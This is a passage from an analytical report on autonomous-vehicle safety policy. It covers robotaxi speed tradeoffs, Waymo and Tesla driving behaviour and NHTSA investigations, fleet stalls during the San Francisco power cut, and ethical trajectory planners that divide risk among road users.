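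| | First fleet at 25 mph | Added at 27 mph | Second fleet at 25 mph | Added at 27 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| Serious injuries | 20 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | 17.7 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Hours saved per added casualty | | 13,900 | | 139,000 |

In the first fleet, the higher speed saves about 50 million seconds for each added casualty. The planner in the earlier example of turning across traffic started with a penalty of 50 million seconds per injury, so it would rate the two speeds almost equally. In the second fleet, the higher speed saves ten times as much time per added casualty, and the same planner would clearly choose it.

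Safer software may therefore do less to make streets safer than people hope. Under a fixed exchange rate, the case for extra speed grows stronger as a fleet gets better at avoiding crashes, so an operator could use part of every safety improvement to shorten trips. Whether it may do so depends on who is entitled to the improvement, and the exchange rate doesn't determine that.

Counting all casualties together also obscures differences in severity. If the operator counts only deaths and serious injuries, the first fleet saves about nine years of time for each one, mostly in amounts of less than a minute.

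Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider, so if this fleet were similar, passengers would save only a little over 150,000 of the 296,000 hours. The operator would gain from all 296,000, since it could cover the same distance with fewer cars. If each car drives 16 hours a day, the hours saved equal a year's driving by about 50 cars, out of a fleet of nearly 700. Passengers would bear some of the added risk, but seat belts and airbags protect them well at these speeds. Most of the added deaths and serious injuries would probably fall on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would save no time unless they also rode in the cars.

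The example probably understates the harm, because it treats 25 and 27 mph as if the cars never stopped. The studies behind the power model generally measure moving traffic, whereas a taxi's average speed includes time stopped at red lights. If a car stands still for 40 seconds in each mile, it must drive at 34.6 mph the rest of the time to average 25, and at 38.6 mph to average 27. That is an 11% rise in moving speed, which under the power model raises deaths by 38%. But an ADS may react faster than a person, and nobody has shown that exponents from human traffic apply to it. The operator can also choose where to speed up, and two extra miles an hour on a wide road with no crossings would do much less harm than the same increase outside a school.

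### Waymo's turn to assertive driving

Until 2025, Waymo's cars were known for extreme politeness. They let other drivers go first at stop signs and sometimes waited for minutes behind a double-parked van. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

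Ludwick's example was a delivery truck that blocks the lane. One rule forbids crossing a double yellow line, and another forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. In terms of ranked rules, Waymo put the rule against obstructing traffic above the rule against crossing the line, at least in this situation.

People in San Francisco noticed other changes. One driver saw two Waymos switch lanes together in a tunnel. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. In September 2025, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but state law at the time did not let them cite a car without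 a driver.

Some of this behavior may not reflect policy. Waymo confirmed that it wanted its cars to cross the double line, but Ludwick would not discuss particular violations. The car in San Bruno may have missed the sign. Bindley heard a second-hand account of a Waymo rolling slowly through a stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Either the witness was wrong or the car did something its designers did not intend. A reviewer would need the software's records to tell these cases apart.

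People disagreed about the change, much as the speed example would suggest. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown. She now rides in them there, although some of the gaps they take in traffic alarm her. Schreiber preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.

Waymo's spokeswoman cited 100 million driverless miles with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had been safe overall, but it is very little evidence about the new behavior, because the total includes years of earlier, less assertive driving. To judge how the change affected safety, Waymo would have to compare crash and near-miss rates on the same streets before and after the relevant releases.

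Waymo is stricter about speed than about lane markings. When it opened freeway trips to the public, it said that the cars would go up to the posted limit, which is 65 mph on some of the roads. InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*, citing CNBC, reports that Waymo said they may exceed the limit only "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances". Keeping to the limit lengthens trips only slightly, since ten miles take 74 seconds longer at 65 mph than at 75. The exception is reasonable because a car may need to accelerate out of the way of a truck, but its scope depends on what Waymo counts as extraordinary. This matters less while Waymo's cars are off the freeways.

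### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla, by contrast, lets users choose a faster driving style. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) recounts that Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max" on October 16, 2025. Tesla had used the name in 2018 for an option in an earlier driver-assistance system. The release notes for version 14.1.2 of the supervised software, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode's killer feature*, describe a mode that "comes with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry", the next fastest profile. Tesla also reposted a user's description of the car weaving through traffic, which ended "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

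At about the same time, Tesla removed the more precise speed control. In version 13, a driver could set how far above the limit the car might go, such as 10% or 15%, according to an owner's complaint to the regulator, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025). Version 14 replaced this setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Each profile determines both the speed and how often the car overtakes, so a driver can't choose frequent lane changes at a modest speed.

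Drivers can still change profile during a trip, brake, or take over. One owner also found a speed cap that applies when the software is driving, described in *FSD v14 max speed workaround helpful in bad conditions*. The driver can change the cap only while the car is parked and can't set it below 50 mph, so it doesn't help on a street with a 25 mph limit.

How a car drives in a given profile also changes with updates. Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy* describes owners who find "Standard" too fast, and a car in "Mad Max" that drove 32 mph in a 35 mph zone in January 2026. A customer's speed policy may therefore change from one month to the next even if the customer never touches the setting.

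In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, rejected calls to restore the old control. "Max speed control is an anti pattern," he wrote, adding that Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences. This approach has some merit, since many drivers don't know exactly what speed they want until the car gets it wrong, and a fixed cap can't adapt to rain or a clear road. But Tesla would presumably infer those preferences from what people in the car do, such as braking or taking over. A pedestrian who thinks the car is too fast has no way to tell it so, and software that learned only from its users would tend to learn a speed that suits them.

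The owners' strongest complaint is about responsibility, because the driver gets the ticket if the software speeds. A driver writing in Electrek (2026) accepted responsibility for the car but argued that anyone who must answer for its speed should be able to set it. That argument is hard to rebut. A driver can supervise by watching the speedometer and switching profiles, but has to correct the software repeatedly where setting one number used to be enough.

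The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, asked Tesla for information about the mode within days of its release. It told Reuters that "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*). NHTSA already had a wider investigation open, begun on October 7, 2025, and covering about 2.88 million vehicles. The opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), cites 58 incidents, most involving red lights or the wrong lane, and allows the investigation to consider other kinds of violation.

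In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed records and defined the alleged defect more specifically in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The definition covers red lights, driving the wrong way, misuse of lanes, railroad crossings and poor warnings to the driver, but does not mention speed limits or speed profiles. NHTSA later gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to answer some of the questions. A separate, more advanced NHTSA investigation of the software concerns poor visibility.

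If a Tesla robotaxi speeds, NHTSA can't hold a human driver responsible. In October 2026, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none involving a crash or injury. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, the agency has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide whether to investigate, so its deadline is around January 21, 2027.

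### The rolling-stop recall

NHTSA has previously overruled a deliberate choice to break a traffic rule, and the clearest case also involved Tesla. In October 2020 Tesla released software that let cars in its Full Self-Driving test programme roll through some stop signs. Tesla later stated openly, in a menu of driving profiles, that the "Assertive" setting might perform rolling stops.

Tesla programmed its cars to roll through all-way stops more carefully than many human drivers do. A car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph, but only if every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

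NHTSA nevertheless considered it a safety risk. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to remove the feature. The recall, made public on February 1, covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla carried it out with a remote update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by rolling stops.

The absence of crashes was weak evidence of safety, because a small increase in risk would take a long time to show up in a fleet of that size. The conditions also worked only if the car had detected everyone nearby. If its cameras missed a cyclist, it would roll through when it should have stopped. A full stop takes a few seconds, which gives the software another chance to detect the cyclist and gives the cyclist time to react.

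A human was supervising each of those 53,822 cars and was legally responsible for obeying the stop sign. NHTSA still treated the software's behavior as a defect, so the driver's responsibility can't by itself explain why the agency has taken no similar step against "Mad Max". NHTSA also regards speed as within its remit. A second Tesla recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 vehicles and was partly for failing to respond adequately to changes in the posted limit. One plausible explanation is that a defect is harder to prove for "Mad Max". Tesla had written the rolling stop as an explicit feature with a numerical threshold, whereas how far a "Mad Max" car exceeds the limit depends on the traffic, the software version and the car's estimate of the limit.

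The same difficulty could affect stop signs. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports of cars rolling through stops again soon after "Mad Max" appeared. By then, Tesla had moved to a neural network that learns largely from recorded driving, and such a network could learn to roll through stops without any engineer deciding to allow it. In that case, a regulator would have no threshold to remove and would have to ask for evidence that the retrained network stops.

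### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, published in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had dropped off a passenger outside the school and was traveling at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front, near the right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

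In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

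The comparison is probably fair as a test of reactions. Computers can begin braking sooner than people, and at such short range a fraction of a second makes a large difference. But the human driver in Waymo's model starts at the same speed as the car, so the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed.

Simple physics suggests how much the starting speed mattered. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, this amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that braked just as hard from the same place would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the human driver in Waymo's model, the amount is only 17² − 14² = 93. But if that driver had approached at 10 mph, the impact speed would have been at most √(100 − 93), or less than 3 mph, so even with slower reactions the driver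 would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo did.

These figures are approximate, since braking is never perfectly steady, and they leave out timing. The girl had crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so a slightly slower car might have missed her.

It is less clear whether Waymo's car broke the speed limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argued that the car was likely going over 15 mph moments before the crash. That is possible, because a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the car had just turned at a stop sign and may have been accelerating as it left the slower zone. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed at the boundary.

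A car can obey the speed limit and still be going too fast. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, according to its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency pointed to the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It later asked Waymo how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect groups of children. NHTSA is also examining Waymo's conduct around school buses through a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, which Claims Journal reported in November in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

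British and UN rules compare an automated driving system with a competent and careful driver, who would be judged partly on how they approached a hazard. Many parents would expect someone passing a school at half past eight, with cars double-parked and children getting out, to drive well below 17 mph. An operator could meet that expectation by lowering its fleet's speed cap near schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Driving 300 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 adds about 16 seconds.

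## Deciding when a vehicle should stop and wait

When the right action is uncertain, stopping usually protects the car. A stopped car seldom causes a serious crash, and if another driver rear-ends it, the police will usually blame that driver. If regulators and newspapers judge an operator by its crashes, the operator has good reason to make its cars stop early and wait a long time. The people stuck behind them lose time, which crash statistics rarely include.

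In the earlier example of turning across traffic, the planner counted the car's own delay but not the delay to people behind it. Waiting 8 seconds had a penalty of 13, compared with 15 for going, so the car waited. Including the delay to one driver behind would raise the penalty for waiting to 21, and the car would go.

Some people behind a stopped vehicle have much more to lose than 8 seconds. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% with each minute before defibrillation if nobody gives CPR. If a stalled robotaxi delays the ambulance and the patient dies, the death certificate will list heart disease, and the death won't appear in the robotaxi's crash record.

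### The safe stop and remote help

When a vehicle cannot or should not continue a trip, it falls back to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions many regulators use, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped on the hard shoulder meets that definition, and arguably so does one stopped in the middle of a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE to add a minimum standard. Smith argues that if a system pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it may not belong in SAE's Level 4, the class for systems that can reach a safe state without human help.

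Leaving the lane can be more dangerous than stopping in it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A fleet policy has to distinguish between situations where the car should stop at once, pull over or keep moving slowly.

Often a car stops only because its software needs guidance from a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the scene and confirms that the car may go or suggests a path, while the software does the driving. Waymo's remote team helps stopped cars little more than once a minute across all of California, so a small team can keep up on an ordinary day.

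### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked remote staff to confirm that it could proceed, and waited in place for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment".

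Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission make it possible to reconstruct the day. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
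| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation behind the power cut, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation climb far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
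| 5:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo later blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher calling about Grant Avenue is still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of obstruction than at any other time that day |

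Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo cautions that this count includes stops in ordinary traffic congestion and stops by cars that had parked out of the way. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some accounts of the day mention 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

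The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, once for 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the line in total, mostly on hold.

Waymo's and the city's counts are both incomplete. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA believes its own records greatly understate the problem because staff were busy running buses and answering emergencies.

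Waymo blames the backlog of requests, which explains much of the evening but probably not the car at the substation at 2:20, more than two hours before the surge. Suspending the service stopped new rides but could not clear the streets at once, because cars already in the queue still needed answers and some of the cars heading for a depot presumably had to cross more dark junctions.

Waymo has since installed an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that in such a region the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue far more cheaply than hiring staff for a rare event,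 but it removes a check that Waymo's engineers once thought necessary. Whether that is wise depends on how often remote staff answered "no". If they almost never did, the check added delay and very little safety.

### Why the rule failed at scale

Requesting confirmation makes sense for a single car because the wait is usually short and a wrong decision at a dark junction could kill someone. But the rule depends on few cars making requests at once, and a power cut causes many to do so.

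Suppose five remote assistants look after 800 cars, and each can answer one request a minute. On a normal day each car asks once every 400 minutes. That makes two requests a minute, and the average wait is about a second. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every 80 minutes. Ten requests now arrive each minute, but the staff can answer only five, so the queue grows by about five cars a minute. The growth gradually slows because a waiting car makes no new requests. After t minutes, the number of cars waiting is roughly

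W = (N − cT) × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where N is the number of cars, c is the number of requests that staff can answer per minute, and T is the number of minutes between requests from a moving car. If N is smaller than cT, the staff keep up and no lasting queue forms. A car that joins the queue waits about W/c minutes.

| Situation in the power cut | Requests a minute at first | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for the next car |
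|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cars, 5 staff | 3.75 | Hardly any | Under half a minute |
| 800 cars, 5 staff | 10 | 211 | 42 minutes |
| 800 cars, 8 staff | 10 | 84 | 11 minutes |
| 1,600 cars, 10 staff | 20 | 422 | 42 minutes |
| 800 cars, 5 staff, cars ask a quarter as often | 2.5 | Hardly any | A few seconds |

With the same staff, the stop-and-wait rule works for 300 cars but fails badly for 800, even though each car behaves the same way. If an operator doubles both its fleet and its staff, the waiting time stays the same, but twice as many cars block the streets.

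These numbers are illustrative. Waymo told the supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The example has fewer operators per vehicle, on the assumption that not all 70 would be free to deal with one city.

Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests strictly in order, even a car in front of an ambulance has to wait until they have handled earlier requests. Waymo has since created a kind of triage for operational problems, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing.

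### Wuhan and Austin

A lost connection most likely caused the robotaxi outage in Wuhan. A traffic police officer estimated that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads on the evening of March 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some stalled on elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours.

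凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. That fits what a customer-service agent told one passenger. But by September Baidu had published neither the specific cause nor its fixes, and service had resumed only in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

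According to the commentary, several drivers also failed to avoid the stationary cars and hit them from behind. Stopping on a fast road may therefore not reduce crashes. If the cars in Wuhan could not reach remote staff, having more staff would not have helped. China's draft mandatory safety standard would require a car's own software to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

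The Austin case involved only a few cars, but the stakes were higher. Just before 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar on West Sixth Street. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped in the middle of a nearby street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Waymo and the emergency medical service confirmed this to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

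A second blockage attracted less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymos lined up at a junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. The Austin Chronicle reported from a council committee meeting in April that officers waved the cars on for several minutes while the light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. The city had expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene, but the company set a much smaller zone.

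City officials concluded that the first blockage did not affect patient care. Other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. But the same obstruction could matter a great deal when only one ambulance is on its way.

### Rules against obstruction

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of UN Regulation 185, the new international rules for automated driving systems, concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. The word "unreasonable" is difficult to apply because almost every manoeuvre makes somebody adjust. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a revision to the guidance on this paragraph that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026. The revision would make clear that a car may join a motorway, slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even if others have to change speed.

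The clarification is useful because an operator that followed a strict reading might make its cars too cautious to merge. But it does not set a time limit, and a car waiting for a gap delays the driver behind just as a car waiting for a remote assistant does. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether a competent and careful driver would have waited there. The test could still miss a fleet-wide failure if regulators apply it to one car at a time, because a two-minute stop that looks tolerable for one car may not be tolerable when 200 cars stop at once.

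A companion UK proposal would require strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police and other road-safety staff, such as an order to move out of the way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. An operator that relies on remote intervention needs enough staff for the busiest hour, or the officer will have to wait in the same queue as everyone else.

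Rules that California adopted on April 28, 2026, require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials may also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules also created notices of noncompliance for traffic violations. The state phased in some provisions, and a 2024 law, AB 1777, set July 1, 2026, as the deadline for the line for first responders.

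The December fire near Grant Avenue shows what these duties might change. The city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32. Under the new rules, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to direct its cars away, and the dispatcher would not have been on hold at 5:53. But even if the company answers quickly, a stalled car may be unable to follow an instruction to leave. The two duties also don't cover ordinary crowds. On July 4, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

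SFMTA wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. Waymo argued in its filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking. The queue example supports the city's position, because a plan that worked for last year's fleet can fail for a larger one this year, even if the software hasn't changed.

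### What a reviewer should ask for

The most useful figure is blocking time, the total minutes that stopped cars obstruct a lane others need. A reviewer should ask for the longest cases and the worst hour as well as the average, because a long run of quiet days can make the average look harmless. Location also matters. A five-minute blockage outside a fire station can do more harm than an hour-long one in a cul-de-sac. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

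The operator should also provide, for its busiest hour, the number of remote requests per minute, the number of staff on shift and the time to answer. It should be able to explain what a car does if no answer comes within two minutes, and demonstrate this by cutting the connection to a group of test cars. Waymo tried another precaution for a storm on November 18, 2026, reducing its fleet in advance and then pausing service. At least one car still blocked a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

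An operator can cut its blocking time by making its cars go when they are unsure. A reviewer therefore also needs to see how often cars go when they should wait, by entering closed lanes, taking another driver's turn at a dark signal, passing a police officer who is holding traffic, or forcing others to brake hard. If blocking time falls after an update but these errors rise, the operator has probably just made its cars less cautious, whereas if both fall, the software has probably become better at interpreting the scene.

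Police hand signals would make a good test, because Waymo's cars have both waited and moved when they shouldn't. In Austin, they would not go when officers waved them on. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo may have over-corrected, but nothing public connects the recall to the changes it made after the power cut, and cars that misread gestures would make both mistakes at any level of caution. To tell whether it over-corrected, a reviewer would need the rate of each error per encounter with an officer, before and after each release.

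## Dividing risk between passengers and people outside

Suppose an autonomous car is passing a cyclist on its right while a truck drives alongside on its left. Moving 30 centimetres to the left makes the cyclist slightly safer and the passenger slightly less safe. Almost certainly nobody gets hurt either way. But a large fleet may make passes like this thousands of times a day, and its planner will tend to make the same tradeoff each time.

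Engineers often define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure harm on a scale from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the worst possible injury. The table below applies this definition of risk to three positions in the lane. The numbers are invented and assume that a collision would do harm of 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.25 to the passenger, who is protected by a seat belt and the vehicle's body. They leave out the small risk to the truck driver. All figures are per 100 million passes.

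| Position | Collisions with cyclist | Cyclist's risk | Collisions with truck | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Middle | 12 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Near the truck | 10 | 5 | 24 | 6 | 11 |

A planner that counts only the passenger's risk drives near the cyclist. One that minimises total risk drives in the middle, and one that makes the two risks as equal as possible drives near the truck. If Waymo's fleet made one such pass every ten miles, it would take a little over three years to make 100 million of them. At that rate, driving near the truck instead of near the cyclist would prevent about four collisions with cyclists a year and add about six with trucks.

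An operator can also choose something in between by weighting the passenger's risk. If that risk counts k times as much as the cyclist's, the weighted totals for the three positions are 12 + k, 6 + 3k and 5 + 6k. The middle position has the lowest total when k is between one third and three. If k is above three, the car drives near the cyclist.

### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that divides risk according to explicit principles, and published its code. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It discards paths that fail certain requirements and scores the rest with a cost function.

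To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If an 1,800 kg car hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. The planner then converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, using curves fitted to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without a vehicle's protection. The calculation excludes age, gender and other personal characteristics by design.

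Five principles determine which path the planner chooses. In the example of the cyclist and the truck, they pull in different directions:

| Principle | How it enters the planner | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk | Average risk across all road users | Middle |
| Equality | Average difference in risk between each pair of road users | Near the truck |
| Priority for the worst-off | Greatest possible harm to anyone, however improbable | Favours slowing down, since a collision at a given speed is about equally harmful in all three positions |
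| Responsibility | A discount on the risk of people who create the danger | Depends on whether the cyclist or the truck driver breaks a rule |
| Maximum acceptable risk | A threshold that removes riskier paths if a safer one exists | Staying behind the cyclist if all three positions exceed it |

The last principle is a hard limit. The other four enter the cost function as a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

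The terms stand for overall risk (B), equality (E), the worst-off (M) and responsibility (R). The planner normally adds penalties for discomfort and lost time. If no path meets its requirements, it drops both penalties and bases its choice on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risk under the ethical one.

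The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. They had to leave the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. They weighted the principles equally as an example, and think the actual weights should come from a social consensus.

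*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) recounts critics' objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The principles conflict in the lane example, where average risk is lower in the middle (4.5, versus 5.5 near the truck), but the two people's risks are closer to equal near the truck (a difference of 1, versus 3 in the middle). If the planner gives these two terms equal weight, the totals are 7.5 in the middle and 6.5 near the truck, so it drives near the truck and accepts a higher average risk for the sake of equality. If equality has less than half the weight of average risk, it drives in the middle. The principles alone therefore don't determine what the car does, because someone still has to choose the weights.

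An equality term can also lead the planner to make one person worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a fourth position gave both people a risk of 6. It would score 6 + 0 = 6 and beat all the others, although compared with the middle position, the cyclist would be no safer and the passenger would face twice the risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Most people hold moral principles that sometimes conflict, so this conflict is no reason to abandon the approach. But an operator that uses an equality term should have a rule that stops the planner from raising one person's risk when nobody else gains.

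The responsibility principle is more troubling in practice. The planner works out where each road user could legally and physically go, and treats someone outside that area as responsible for a resulting collision. It then gives that person's risk less weight, though never zero. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. However, the planner would probably also give less weight to the risk to a child who runs into the road from behind a parked car. The researchers acknowledge that someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for their life, and that the planner can't tell which.

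As published, the formula for overall risk divides by the number of road users, but the formula for responsibility does not. Taken literally, in a scene with four road users, any discount above a quarter would make the two terms together reward the car for adding to the risk of the person at fault. Dividing both terms by the same number fixes the problem.

### Risk from other people's point of view

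The Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's own information. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this misses part of the danger, because other people may have less information about the car than it has about them. Someone with the car in their blind spot can't predict that it is about to cut in. Their planner therefore estimates the expected severity of a collision twice for each pair of road users: once for the car, given its uncertainty about the other person, and once for the other person, given how uncertain they probably are about the car.

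Tests of the planner used 683 simulated scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American freeway. The egoistic version minimised only the car's own risk, the altruistic version minimised only other people's, and the collective version gave the two equal weight. Each version balanced risk against keeping the car on its route at the intended speed.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how well the others could predict the car. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a net benefit. But the collective version did at least as well as the egoistic one on every measure of overall risk.

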